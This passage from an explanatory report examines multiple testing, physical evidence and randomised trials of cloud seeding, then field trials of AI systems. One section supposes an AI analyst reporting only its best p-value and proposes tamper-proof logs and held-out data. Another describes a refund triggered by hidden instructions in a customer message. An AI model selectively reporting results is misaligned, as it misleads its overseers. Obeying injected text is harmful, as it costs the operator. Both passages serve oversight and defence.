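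Silverman (2003), in *A Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement*, used this method to reassess four randomised trials of salt seeding whose experimenters had all reported gains. The South African trial compared 62 seeded storms with 65 unseeded ones. Silverman inferred five tests from the original design, one for each ten-minute period between 10 and 60 minutes after a crew selected a storm. A trial in Mexico, with 47 seeded and 52 unseeded storms, was designed to repeat the South African one, and Silverman calculated the same figures for it. Before selection, the seeded storms already had 36% more rain than the unseeded ones in South Africa and 13% more in Mexico, and the adjusted columns allow for this difference.

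| Minutes after selection | South Africa: effect (p) | South Africa, adjusted | Mexico: effect (p) | Mexico, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +21% (0.192) | +6% (0.252) | +42% (0.072) | +29% (0.004) |
| 20–30 | +38% (0.096) | +23% (0.096) | +56% (0.094) | +42% (0.006) |
| 30–40 | +62% (0.038) | +50% (0.032) | +91% (0.038) | +73% (0.014) |
| 40–50 | +116% (0.006) | +104% (0.006) | +72% (0.088) | +56% (0.032) |
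| 50–60 | +133% (0.014) | +122% (0.020) | +86% (0.098) | +68% (0.046) |

In South Africa, the 40–50 minute result has a p-value of 0.006, which is below the threshold of 0.01. Silverman decided which tests the design implied after the trial was over, but the result would still pass if he had counted as many as eight.

Silverman also divided the South African storms by place and size. Near Bethlehem, small seeded storms had about four times as much rain as small unseeded ones, while large seeded storms had 25% less than large unseeded ones. He rightly called these results exploratory, because the group of small Bethlehem storms, like the warm days at Climax, was chosen after the trial had finished.

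The Mexican experimenters copied South Africa's flares, seeding procedures and rules for choosing storms, and used some pilots with experience there, but they did not copy its statistical tests. Their design listed five measures to compare in each of three ten-minute periods, from 20 to 50 minutes after a storm was selected, and three more for the storm as a whole. A Bonferroni correction for these 18 tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003. Silverman concluded that no test was likely to meet that threshold, so the trial had failed to repeat the South African result.

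He added that the Mexican result would have been significant if the design had specified the same tests as South Africa's. That is true only of the adjusted figures. None of the unadjusted figures, which he had treated as the planned analysis for South Africa, meets the 0.01 threshold. The Mexican team could have avoided the need to correct for multiple tests by specifying only one, for the 40–50 minute period where South Africa had found its effect. That test would have been significant with the adjustment (0.032) but not without it (0.088). Whether the Mexican trial confirmed South Africa's result therefore depends on whether the figures are adjusted, which nobody decided beforehand.

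The other two trials specified fewer tests. Thailand's had two, so each needed a p-value of 0.025 or lower. Across 67 groups of clouds, rain up to 30 minutes after treatment was 10% higher with seeding (p = 0.44), and rain over the clouds' whole lifetime was 109% higher (p = 0.02). India's trial had one test and found a 24% increase over 160 days (p = 0.04). But it was a crossover trial, and the 24% combines a 65% increase in the northern area with an 8% decrease in the southern one. Silverman tried to get the original data and learned that the people who had worked on the trial had retired.

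Three of the four trials therefore passed after correction. Silverman still judged salt seeding unproven, because the theory behind it could not explain increases so large or so late. The Bonferroni correction also accounts only for the multiple tests within each trial, not for Silverman's choice of trials that had reported gains. Three passes would be remarkable if only four trials had been run, but at the 5% level chance alone would produce about three in sixty.

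### What the corrections cost

A stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. The table uses Israel 4's noise level and 206 units.

| Planned tests | Chance of a false positive without correction | Bonferroni threshold | Chance of detecting a true 20% effect | Units needed to detect a 10% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 83% | 690 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 61% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 42% | 1,500 |
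| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00005 | 10% | 2,500 |

The second column assumes independent tests, and the last gives the units needed for 80% power.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the average share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant, rather than the chance of any false positive. The usual procedure comes from Yosef Hochberg and Yoav Benjamini, who later worked on Israel 4. Researchers list their *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no higher than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and declare the first *k* results significant.

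For South Africa's five unadjusted p-values, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The two smallest p-values, 0.006 and 0.014, are within their limits, but the third, 0.038, exceeds 0.03, and the other two also exceed theirs. Two periods are therefore significant, compared with one under Bonferroni. With Mexico's adjusted figures, all five periods are significant instead of two.

This procedure suits a search whose findings will be tested again, because a few false leads are acceptable if they are easy to check. It is less suitable for deciding whether to pay for seeding. If an operator has 19 true results about cloud droplets and one false result about rainfall, only 5% of its findings are false, but the water agency is paying for more rain. Neither method works if researchers leave tests that found no effect out of the count.

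### Exploring first, then testing

Simpson credits the statistician Tukey with the distinction between exploration and confirmation. Tukey compared data analysis to detective work. A detective allowed only one question, chosen before reaching the scene, will rarely solve a case. Kruskal saw significance tests as a way for excited investigators to discipline themselves, but warned that too strict a policy would prevent discoveries. A single fixed test of Whitetop's overall rainfall would not have shown that tall and medium clouds might respond differently.

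Researchers also cannot always know what to test. *Results of the South African cloud seeding experiments using hygroscopic flares* (2011) explains that an earlier South African trial with dry ice was exploratory because the team did not yet know what response to expect. That trial drew attention to clouds in which droplets were probably already colliding and merging, which salt is meant to speed up.

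A staged programme allows both exploration and a fair test. In the first stage, researchers may try as many analyses as they like. They then write down one claim, specifying the kind of storm, measurement, period and calculation, and test it on storms nobody has examined. An Illinois programme that began in 1978 planned preparatory research, followed by separate exploratory and confirmatory phases.

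Dividing the data makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a team has 412 storms and 20 possible effects to test, and only one effect is real, a 20% increase in rain. At Israel 4's noise level, testing all 20 on all the storms with a Bonferroni correction gives an 81% chance of detecting the real effect. If the team instead tests all 20 on the first 206 storms at the 5% level, then retests the significant ones on the other 206 with a Bonferroni correction, the chance is about 63%.

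Bonferroni is more efficient here, but it requires a complete list of the possible effects. The staged programme works even if the team tried 2,000 analyses in the first stage and remembers only the best one, because the team didn't use the second stage's storms to choose it. But if the researchers change the claim after seeing those storms, they will need a third stage.

### Counting an AI analyst's attempts

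Several research groups spent more than a decade reanalysing Whitetop, but an AI agent can run thousands of tests in an afternoon at little cost. Suppose a company asks an agent to examine a trial of its customer service system using 25 outcomes, 20 groups of customers and 4 rules for excluding cases. Of the 2,000 possible analyses, about 100 will be significant at the 5% level even if the system has no effect. If the agent reports only the analysis with the lowest p-value, 0.0004, a manager will probably find it convincing. But if the 2,000 tests were independent, chance alone would produce a p-value at least that low 55% of the time.

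The company therefore needs a full log of the analyses, kept by software the agent can't edit. The log should include analyses the agent abandoned, repeated with different settings or ran in an earlier session. It should also show when the agent first saw the outcomes, because looking at a chart before choosing a test can bias the choice without adding to the number of tests. If several agents work on the same data, the company has to count all their analyses together.

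An automated search also allows a better correction. The company can redraw the assignments at random, as in a randomization test, and have a fresh copy of the agent repeat the whole search on each redrawn version. If the best result from the real data is stronger than the best result from 95% of the redrawn versions, it is significant at the 5% level. This accounts for overlap between the tests and for choices the agent makes during the search. The copies must not have access to the original findings or to any record of which version is real, and each needs the same instructions and amount of computation.

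Many companies have enough cases to use the staged approach instead. They could give the agent half the cases to explore and keep the outcomes of the other half on a system the agent can't access. The agent would then submit one claim and the exact code to test it, and the system would run the code once. If the agent could keep submitting claims until one passed, it would soon be searching the second half too.

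## Can the effect be traced physically, step by step?

Researchers can follow the silver iodide from one aircraft through one cloud instead of comparing rainfall totals. For seeding to work, the wind has to carry the silver iodide into air that contains supercooled water, and droplets there have to freeze. The crystals then have to grow heavy enough to fall before the wind takes them past the target, and more snow has to reach the ground than would have fallen anyway.

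### Zigzags over Idaho

Researchers first observed the whole sequence from silver iodide to snow on the ground in the winter of 2017, during a field experiment over Idaho's Payette Mountains called SNOWIE (Seeded and Natural Orographic Wintertime Clouds: The Idaho Experiment). The National Science Foundation funded the research. Idaho Power, a utility that seeds clouds to get more water for its hydroelectric dams, paid for the seeding aircraft.

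*Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* (French, Friedrich and colleagues, 2018) describes two of the flights. One aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, releasing silver iodide from flares. A second flew along the wind to take measurements inside the cloud, while two mountaintop radars scanned the area. Meteorologists measure radar echoes in dBZ, a scale on which an extra 10 means an echo ten times as strong. Supercooled droplets give an echo of about −5 dBZ at most, while ice crystals a millimetre across give 10 to 20 dBZ or more, so new crystals are easy to see on radar in a cloud with almost no natural ice.

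The team expected a zigzag of radar echoes, because the wind carries each line of silver iodide away while the aircraft turns for the next pass, and a zigzag appeared on the first flight. The crew had dropped some flares about 3 kilometres apart and burned others on the aircraft in a continuous trail. The radar showed separate spots on passes with only dropped flares, and unbroken lines on most passes with both kinds. Natural snow would be unlikely to match the spacing of the flares, even if it started in the right place at the right time by chance. An aircraft can also freeze droplets just by flying through a cloud, but that would leave a continuous line rather than separate spots.

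The second flight included an accidental check. The crew flew the last four of six passes about a kilometre above the cloud, so the flares burned out before reaching it, and only two lines appeared on the radar.

The research aircraft found the first of these lines within about a kilometre of where the wind should have carried it. On its first pass, the aircraft flew just beneath the new crystals, through air with 0.08 grams of liquid water per cubic metre and no detectable ice. Seven minutes later, the crystals had fallen to the aircraft's level. The liquid water had dropped by half, and there were about four ice crystals per litre, compared with one per 100 litres outside the line. Twenty minutes after that, the instruments found no liquid water in the line, and the line's radar echo reached from the top of the cloud to the ground.

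This is very strong evidence that silver iodide can turn supercooled water into falling snow, but French and colleagues say their data don't show whether seeding is effective. They call the work a first step. The next steps are to find out how often suitable conditions occur and how much extra snow falls over a season.

### From echoes to acre-feet

Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, estimated the amount of water from these two flights and a third. To convert radar echoes into snowfall they used the standard formula

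Z = aSᵇ

where Z is the strength of the echo on an ordinary scale, S is the snowfall rate in millimetres of water per hour, and a and b depend on the size and shape of the snowflakes. The choice matters a great deal. With b = 2, the same echo means 2.2 times as much snow if a is 100 as it does if a is 500. For each day, the team used the values that best matched the snow gauges under the seeding lines, and calculated a range from other plausible values.

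| Date in 2017 | Seeding lines | Minutes of seeding | Water (acre-feet) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | 2 | 20 | 100 | 64–157 |
| 20 January | 8 | 86 | 196 | 146–354 |
| 31 January | 2 | 24 | 275 | 152–389 |

An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres. The water would have been between 0.05 and 0.14 millimetres deep if spread evenly over the area where it fell.

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in converting radar echoes to snowfall. The team removed natural echoes around the lines by hand, but acknowledged that the seeded clouds might have produced some snow anyway. This hardly matters for 20 January, when there was almost no natural snow. On 19 January, one gauge collected 0.2 millimetres in the five minutes when the lines passed over it, and snow falling at the rate measured just before and after would account for about half of that.

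On 31 January, two gauges at the same site gave different readings. One recorded 0.25 millimetres of snow as the lines passed and none immediately before or after. The other recorded almost continuous snow starting 25 minutes before the lines arrived, with no noticeable increase when they did. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the snow to seeding because the radar clearly showed the lines overhead. That is a fair reason to think some seeded snow fell there, but the amount is uncertain, and this was the day with the largest total.

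### Three clear cases out of eighteen

SNOWIE included 18 cases of seeding from aircraft. Geerts and Rauber call the three in the table "low-hanging fruit" because there was so little natural snow to hide the effect. They averaged 190 acre-feet. If the other 15 produced nothing, the average for all 18 would be only 32, and it would be lower still if seeding reduced snowfall in some of them. But the average could also be higher than 190, because some of the snowier clouds may have held more supercooled water, and the natural echoes would have hidden any extra snow from them.

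Percentages from single cases are even less useful. In GAO's example, seeding adds 0.2 inches of precipitation, which is a 200% increase if the storm would otherwise have brought 0.1 inches and a 20% increase if it would have brought one inch. On 20 January, when almost nothing would have fallen without seeding, the percentage would be very large.

To estimate a season's gain, researchers need to know how the response to seeding varies with conditions and how common each condition is. The Swiss project CLOUDLAB studies the first of these. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* (Ramelli et al., 2024) describes how a drone repeatedly seeds low winter cloud 1 to 4 kilometres upwind of a measuring site, so that researchers can vary the experimental conditions systematically. They chose this kind of cloud because it stays nearly the same for hours,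 which also makes it unlike most mountain storms.

Idaho Power estimates an average gain of about 10% from its own seeding, according to National Geographic. But Geerts and Rauber wrote in 2022 that no statistical or physical study had firmly established the full effect for a season, or even for a single event. Gannet Hallar, an atmospheric scientist, said in Derouin (2020), *Researchers quantify a seeded snowpack*, that increasing precipitation at one point is different from increasing it over a whole basin.

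### Wyoming's two answers

In Wyoming's pilot project, which ran randomised seeding from 2008 to early 2014, a measured effect can be compared with a simulated one. Researchers had hoped to run 65 to 70 four-hour experiments each winter but found suitable weather for only 25 to 30, according to SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research*. The state legislature extended the funding twice so that they could run more.

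*Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (Rasmussen et al., 2018) reports both results. The randomised crossover between two mountain ranges, with 118 cases, produced the estimate of 3% more snow, with a p-value of 0.28. High Country News misread this as a 28% probability that seeding had nothing to do with the increase.

For the second estimate, the researchers simulated the storms in a weather model with and without silver iodide. Both simulations had the same natural weather, which removed nearly all the noise of a field trial. The researchers repeated this with different starting conditions and versions of the cloud physics, a technique called ensemble modelling. The average gain was 5%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 7%.

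The difference between the measured effect of 3% and the simulated effect of 5% could be due to chance. The trial's p-value of 0.28 implies a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on whether the test was one-sided, so the result is compatible with a true effect of 5% and also with none. The measured effect could also have been too small because gauges catch snow poorly in strong wind and silver iodide sometimes drifted into the mountain range serving as the control. The simulation avoids both problems.

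For the same reason, the trial provides little support for the model, which has weaknesses of its own. Its code assumes that silver iodide freezes supercooled droplets, so running the simulation doesn't test whether it does. SNOWIE makes that assumption much safer, although its aircraft released silver iodide directly into or just above the cloud, while Wyoming's generators stood on the ground. A more serious problem is that supercooled water is among the hardest quantities to predict, and modellers usually check their work against precipitation and rarely against measurements of supercooled water. If every version of the model contains too much supercooled water, every version will overestimate the effect, and the error won't be visible in the range of 3 to 7%.

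Only about 30% of the annual precipitation in these mountains comes from clouds the project considered suitable, so the estimated gains of 5% and 3% in those storms amount to about 1.5% and 1% over the year.

A separate radar study in Wyoming gave a much higher figure. Its leader, Bart Geerts, told the Associated Press (2014) that precipitation rose by about 25% when the seeding plume passed overhead, averaged over 26 selected cases. The study did not examine whether more snow accumulated on the ground. The Wyoming Water Development Commission's *Wyoming Weather Modification Program* combined the statistical, modelling and physical work into an "accumulation of evidence" for a gain of 5 to 15%. The physical work makes a gain above zero more plausible, but it can't justify the higher end of that estimate, because an increase inside selected plumes doesn't establish the same increase across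 a whole mountain range. The federal Bureau of Reclamation reviewed this work and other winter studies and concluded that the proof was "still not in hand".

Researchers can at least use simulation on programmes that nobody randomised. *A Numerical Evaluation of the Impact of Operational Ground-Based Glaciogenic Cloud Seeding* simulates 190 seeded storms over ten winters in Wyoming's Wind River Range. To check such a model against gauges, researchers also need unseeded storms. Without them, if the model predicts 5% too little natural snow, the shortfall will look like a seeding effect.

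### Seven patterns over Alaska

Rainmaker based its August 2026 calculation for Alaska on the SNOWIE method, but in harder conditions. Natural rain was falling throughout. The radar was more than 100 kilometres away, and its lowest beam passed about 2 kilometres above sea level. The company's estimate comes from radar echoes, not gauges on the ground.

After each release, analysts used the wind to work out roughly where an effect should appear, then searched that area for a new radar echo. They found one after all seven missions, 17 to 40 minutes after the release. They drew polygons around each echo by hand and converted the reflectivity inside to rain using 27 versions of the formula. The 27 results averaged 57.6 acre-feet. The company's summary gives a range of 45 to 65, which covers only the middle half of the results. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 42 to 89.

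Rainmaker's best argument is that the pattern repeated. A single echo might be a coincidence, but seven separate releases were each followed by an echo that moved with the wind and developed in a similar way. The company also counted only echoes that persisted from one radar scan to the next, and excluded any that stayed fixed over the terrain. This is reasonable evidence that at least some of the releases had an effect.

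However, the analysts knew when and where the drones had released silver iodide, and nobody tested whether they would have found equally good matches for releases that never happened. All seven missions also took place on one night in one area. If a ridge upwind was producing a small shower every half hour, those showers could have drifted through the search area and passed the company's tests.

Rainmaker could check this cheaply by flying 14 missions and lighting the flares on seven chosen at random. Analysts would receive all 14 flight paths without knowing which missions used flares. By guessing, they would have a 1 in 3,432 chance of picking the right seven.

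The estimate of how much water seeding produced is less certain than the evidence that it had an effect. To allow for natural rain, the company subtracted 5 dBZ from every echo before converting it to rainfall. Because dBZ is a logarithmic scale, this divides every echo by about 3.2 and reduces every rainfall rate by 41 to 44%, depending on b. The calculation therefore always attributes more than half of the rain inside the polygons to seeding, even if the drones did nothing and the analysts drew the polygons around natural showers.

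The error can also go the other way. For an echo of 20 dBZ, with a = 200 and b = 2, the formula gives 0.71 millimetres of rain an hour, and the company's method credits 0.40 millimetres of that to seeding. If natural rain alone would have given 5 dBZ, or 0.13 millimetres an hour, the correct credit is 0.58 millimetres. If it would have given 15 dBZ, the correct credit is 0.31 millimetres.

Natural rain weakened during the operation, and most of the water attributed to seeding came from the early echoes, which formed in the heaviest rain. The second and third echoes together account for more than half of that water. Natural rain may have inflated the total, but the first three missions also used three or four flares each, compared with two in the later ones. Separating these explanations requires a comparison without seeding. Averaged over the area the company counts as wetted, the water attributed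 to seeding is less than 0.3 millimetres deep, while up to 5 millimetres of natural rain fell in the region. A small error in the figure for natural rain could therefore double the seeding estimate or reduce it to zero.

Katja Friedrich, who led the SNOWIE calculations, sees promise in seeding by drone but has doubts about how much snow seeding produces, including in her own team's experiments. She told National Geographic that researchers can produce snow and quantify it, "but really the amount is not as much as we hoped for." She worries that people are overselling cloud seeding because of the water crisis.

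### Trace the process or measure the outcome?

Geerts and Rauber argue that randomised trials of seeding usually cost too much and take too long. Wyoming's project supports their argument. It cost $14 million, according to High Country News, or about $120,000 for each of the 118 cases. At that rate, the thousand or more cases needed to detect the apparent effect would cost at least $120 million and take about 50 years. Even then, a trial might not reveal which clouds respond best. Geerts and Rauber would rather use detailed observations like SNOWIE's to improve weather models, then simulate whole seasons of seeding.

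The case for measuring the outcome is that a water agency pays for the last link in the chain, which physical studies observe least well. The Bureau's verdict reflects this standard. A model that reproduces three clouds with little natural snow may still be inaccurate for storms with a lot of it. Geerts and Rauber mention that modellers had to adjust the wind in one of the three SNOWIE cases before their simulation reproduced the natural cloud. That is acceptable for studying a mechanism, but nobody will have such detailed observations to guide the adjustments for a whole season of storms.

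Physical studies and statistical trials work better together, and Geerts and Rauber acknowledge that they are complementary. Suppose physical studies identify a type of storm in which seeding increases precipitation by 15%, while the average increase over all seeded storms is 5%. At the noise level of the Israel 4 trial, detecting the 15% effect would take about 320 storms, compared with 2,600 for the 5% effect. The result would apply only to that type of storm, but an agency could then pay to seed only those storms.

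GAO concluded in December 2024 that cloud seeding may increase the water supply, but that a lack of reliable information on its effects makes the return on public funding unclear. It accepted SNOWIE as key documentation of how winter seeding works. It also found that some contracts require no independent evaluation and measure only inputs, such as the number of seeding operations. Operators who evaluate their own work have an interest in reporting a positive result, because it could extend their contract. One of GAO's policy options is to use licences and permits to ensure that operators evaluate their work.

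### Rerunning an agent's decisions

Developers can return an AI agent to an earlier moment and run it again, which meteorologists can't do with a cloud. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this to find which step in a run caused a bad result. In one example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The log shows which step sent the money, but the mistake came earlier, when the agent decided to pay.

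The method keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the agent redo that step, and lets the run continue. Since the agent may choose differently each time, the software repeats this many times and measures how often the bad result happens again. If the refund goes out in only 40 of 100 runs when the agent decides again whether to pay, but in all 100 when it redoes the later call to the refund tool, then the decision to pay determined the result.

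Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so a harmless first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice changes the result by more than chance would explain. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, a second method divides the responsibility by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of the others. In an artificial test with a known answer, this method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and almost nothing to a third that didn't, and the total was very close to the correct 0.91.

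These answers concern only the agent's run. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that give reproducible responses, and the method excludes real tools with side effects. A replay of the hypothetical drone agent could show that it would have kept the drones on the ground if not for one reading of the forecast, but not how much snow the storm would have brought unseeded. A developer could connect the replay to a weather model, but the snowfall estimate would be only as good as the model, as in Wyoming.

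Logs that follow an action further into the world have the same limit. Suppose a health service randomly assigns 10,000 patients to receive appointment reminders from an agent and 10,000 to receive none. In the first group, 8,500 patients attend, including 7,000 who opened the message. Tracing each opened message to an attended appointment would credit the agent with 7,000 visits. But if 8,200 patients attend in the group without reminders, the agent added only about 300.

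The traces can still help explain why the gain was so small. If most of the patients who missed their appointments never opened the message, the service could try phoning them. If most of them did read it, delivering the same reminder another way probably won't help.

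## What have trials of AI systems in the world found?

Researchers have tested several AI systems in the field with designs much like those of the seeding trials. The four cases here cover climate, work, health and road safety. Researchers randomised something different in each of the first three cases and did not use randomisation in the fourth.

| Case | Random unit | Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
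|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrail avoidance, 2025 | Route, for 2–3 weeks | Visible contrail per km flown | 11.6% less | 2.1% to 20.3% less |
| Programming tools, 2025 | Task | Time taken | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Clinical assistant, 2025 | Clinician | Odds of treatment failure | 23% lower | 45% lower to 8% higher |
| Driverless cars, to June 2026 | None | Injury crashes per mile | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

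### Steering aircraft around contrails

Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft, and at night they trap heat. Google and American Airlines tested whether AI forecasts could help the airline avoid them during normal flight planning. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 weeks of flights on 28 routes from the United States to Europe. Every two or three weeks, a random draw assigned each route to the treatment or control group. A flight counted only if the forecast showed enough contrail warming to be worth avoiding.

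On treated routes, the dispatchers who plan flights saw a contrail-avoiding plan beside the ordinary ones and could choose any of them. After the trial, software matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights. The table compares three overlapping groups with the 1,172 control flights.

| Treated flights | Number | Reduction in contrails | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assigned | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
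| Avoidance plan released | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
| Released and flown as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

Only the first row compares the flights in their randomly assigned groups (intention to treat). Dispatchers said they used the avoidance plans less when they were busy, and storms that keep dispatchers busy may also affect contrails. To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared each flight's path with its cheapest ordinary plan. According to the forecast, the flights in the last row produced 49% less contrail than they would have on the ordinary plan. This suggests that avoidance works well when crews carry it out, but the check isn't independent because the planning software had used the same forecast to choose the routes.

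If only the 190 released plans made a difference, the whole assigned group should have shown a reduction of about 5%, not 11.6%. The other treated flights, which used ordinary plans, must therefore have produced roughly 7 or 8% less contrail than the control flights. Dispatchers may have adjusted some ordinary plans after seeing the contrail warning, but the difference is at least as likely to be due to chance.

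The draw also split aircraft types unevenly, with Boeing 777s making up 74% of control flights and 50% of treated ones. This made the treated flights appear to use 7.2% less fuel. Correcting for aircraft type reduced the apparent saving to 0.55%, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.044), even though detours to avoid contrails shouldn't save fuel.

One possible reason is that the significance test shuffled individual flights, but the trial assigned whole routes for weeks at a time. There were 2,404 flights but at most about 240 assignments. Flights on one route in the same two weeks share much of their weather, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

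### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI programming tools with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks on a software project they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

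Over 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The researchers used these forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and without the adjustment the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

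Developers have trouble judging the effect of AI because they never see how the same work would have gone without it. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed.

### When developers refuse the control condition

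In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

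Some developers refused to take part in METR's later trial, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participating developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. A participant in the first trial explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that tasks had been withheld then too.

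Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, so it cuts the total by 20%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Withholding a task before the draw leaves a fair comparison for the remaining tasks, just as Israel 4 was a fair test for the days it included. Abandoning a task after the draw is worse because it can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers drop the slowest of these tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is.

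Timing tasks also became harder because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. If an agent takes an hour to do a task and its developer spends 50 minutes of that hour on other work, the agent's task could reasonably count as 10 minutes or as 60.

The newer tools probably save time. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, compared with 19% more in the earlier trial. That change is slightly more than two standard errors, although the earlier figure includes six people who didn't return. METR believes the true saving is larger than its data show, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, but it can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

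Later evidence suggests larger gains but isn't randomised. In a survey published in May 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). In the first trial, developers' perceived speed with AI was about 1.5 times their measured speed, so the same error would turn a true doubling into a reported tripling. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. Epoch AI looked at code contributions to OpenAI's Codex project and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take more than 24 hours unaided. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but no reliable randomised figure exists to replace it.

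METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout, but that would make refusals more likely and leave far fewer experimental units. A piggyback trial of two AI tools would avoid most refusals, but it couldn't measure how long the work takes without AI.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

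Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In the first study, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic received the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of visits.

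Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

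The error rates come from written notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete. If a clinician asks about allergies in every visit but writes down the answer only when the tool flags the gap, the notes will improve even though the care is the same. Fewer errors in the notes therefore don't guarantee healthier patients. Better note-taking probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because raters also found fewer wrong medicines.

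A second trial, from April to July 2025, measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

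Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although slightly more patients in the AI group had one. The decrease appeared only after adjustment, which reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients in the analysis saw clinicians with AI and 24 saw clinicians without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

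Suppose treatment without AI fails for 1% of patients at a clinic with healthier patients and 3% at a clinic with sicker ones, and AI cuts both rates by a fifth. If the AI group has 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 7,000 at the second, it will have 192 failures. A control group with the opposite split will have only 160, even though AI helps at both clinics. It is therefore sensible to compare patients within each clinic. But the interval here includes zero, and an estimate that changes direction when adjusted would deserve caution even if the interval excluded it.

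The trial was also too small for such a rare outcome. With about 4,700 patients in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in failures only if they fell by well over a third. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people. By the usual power rule, that is enough to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

Even that could be too few. If treatment errors cause a third of failures and the rest occur despite correct treatment, cutting errors by 13% would cut failures by about 4%. A trial would need roughly 800,000 patients to detect that. The two Penda studies are therefore compatible. AI Consult probably improves clinicians' decisions, but its effect on patients' health is still unknown.

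### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for a benchmark based on human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes instead of the 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. The interval for this reduction is about 79% to 85%, accounting only for random variation in crash counts.

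Nobody assigned trips at random, so this is a target-control comparison. Its reliability depends on how well the benchmark matches Waymo's driving. The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

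Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but human drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human crash rate to include unreported crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities.

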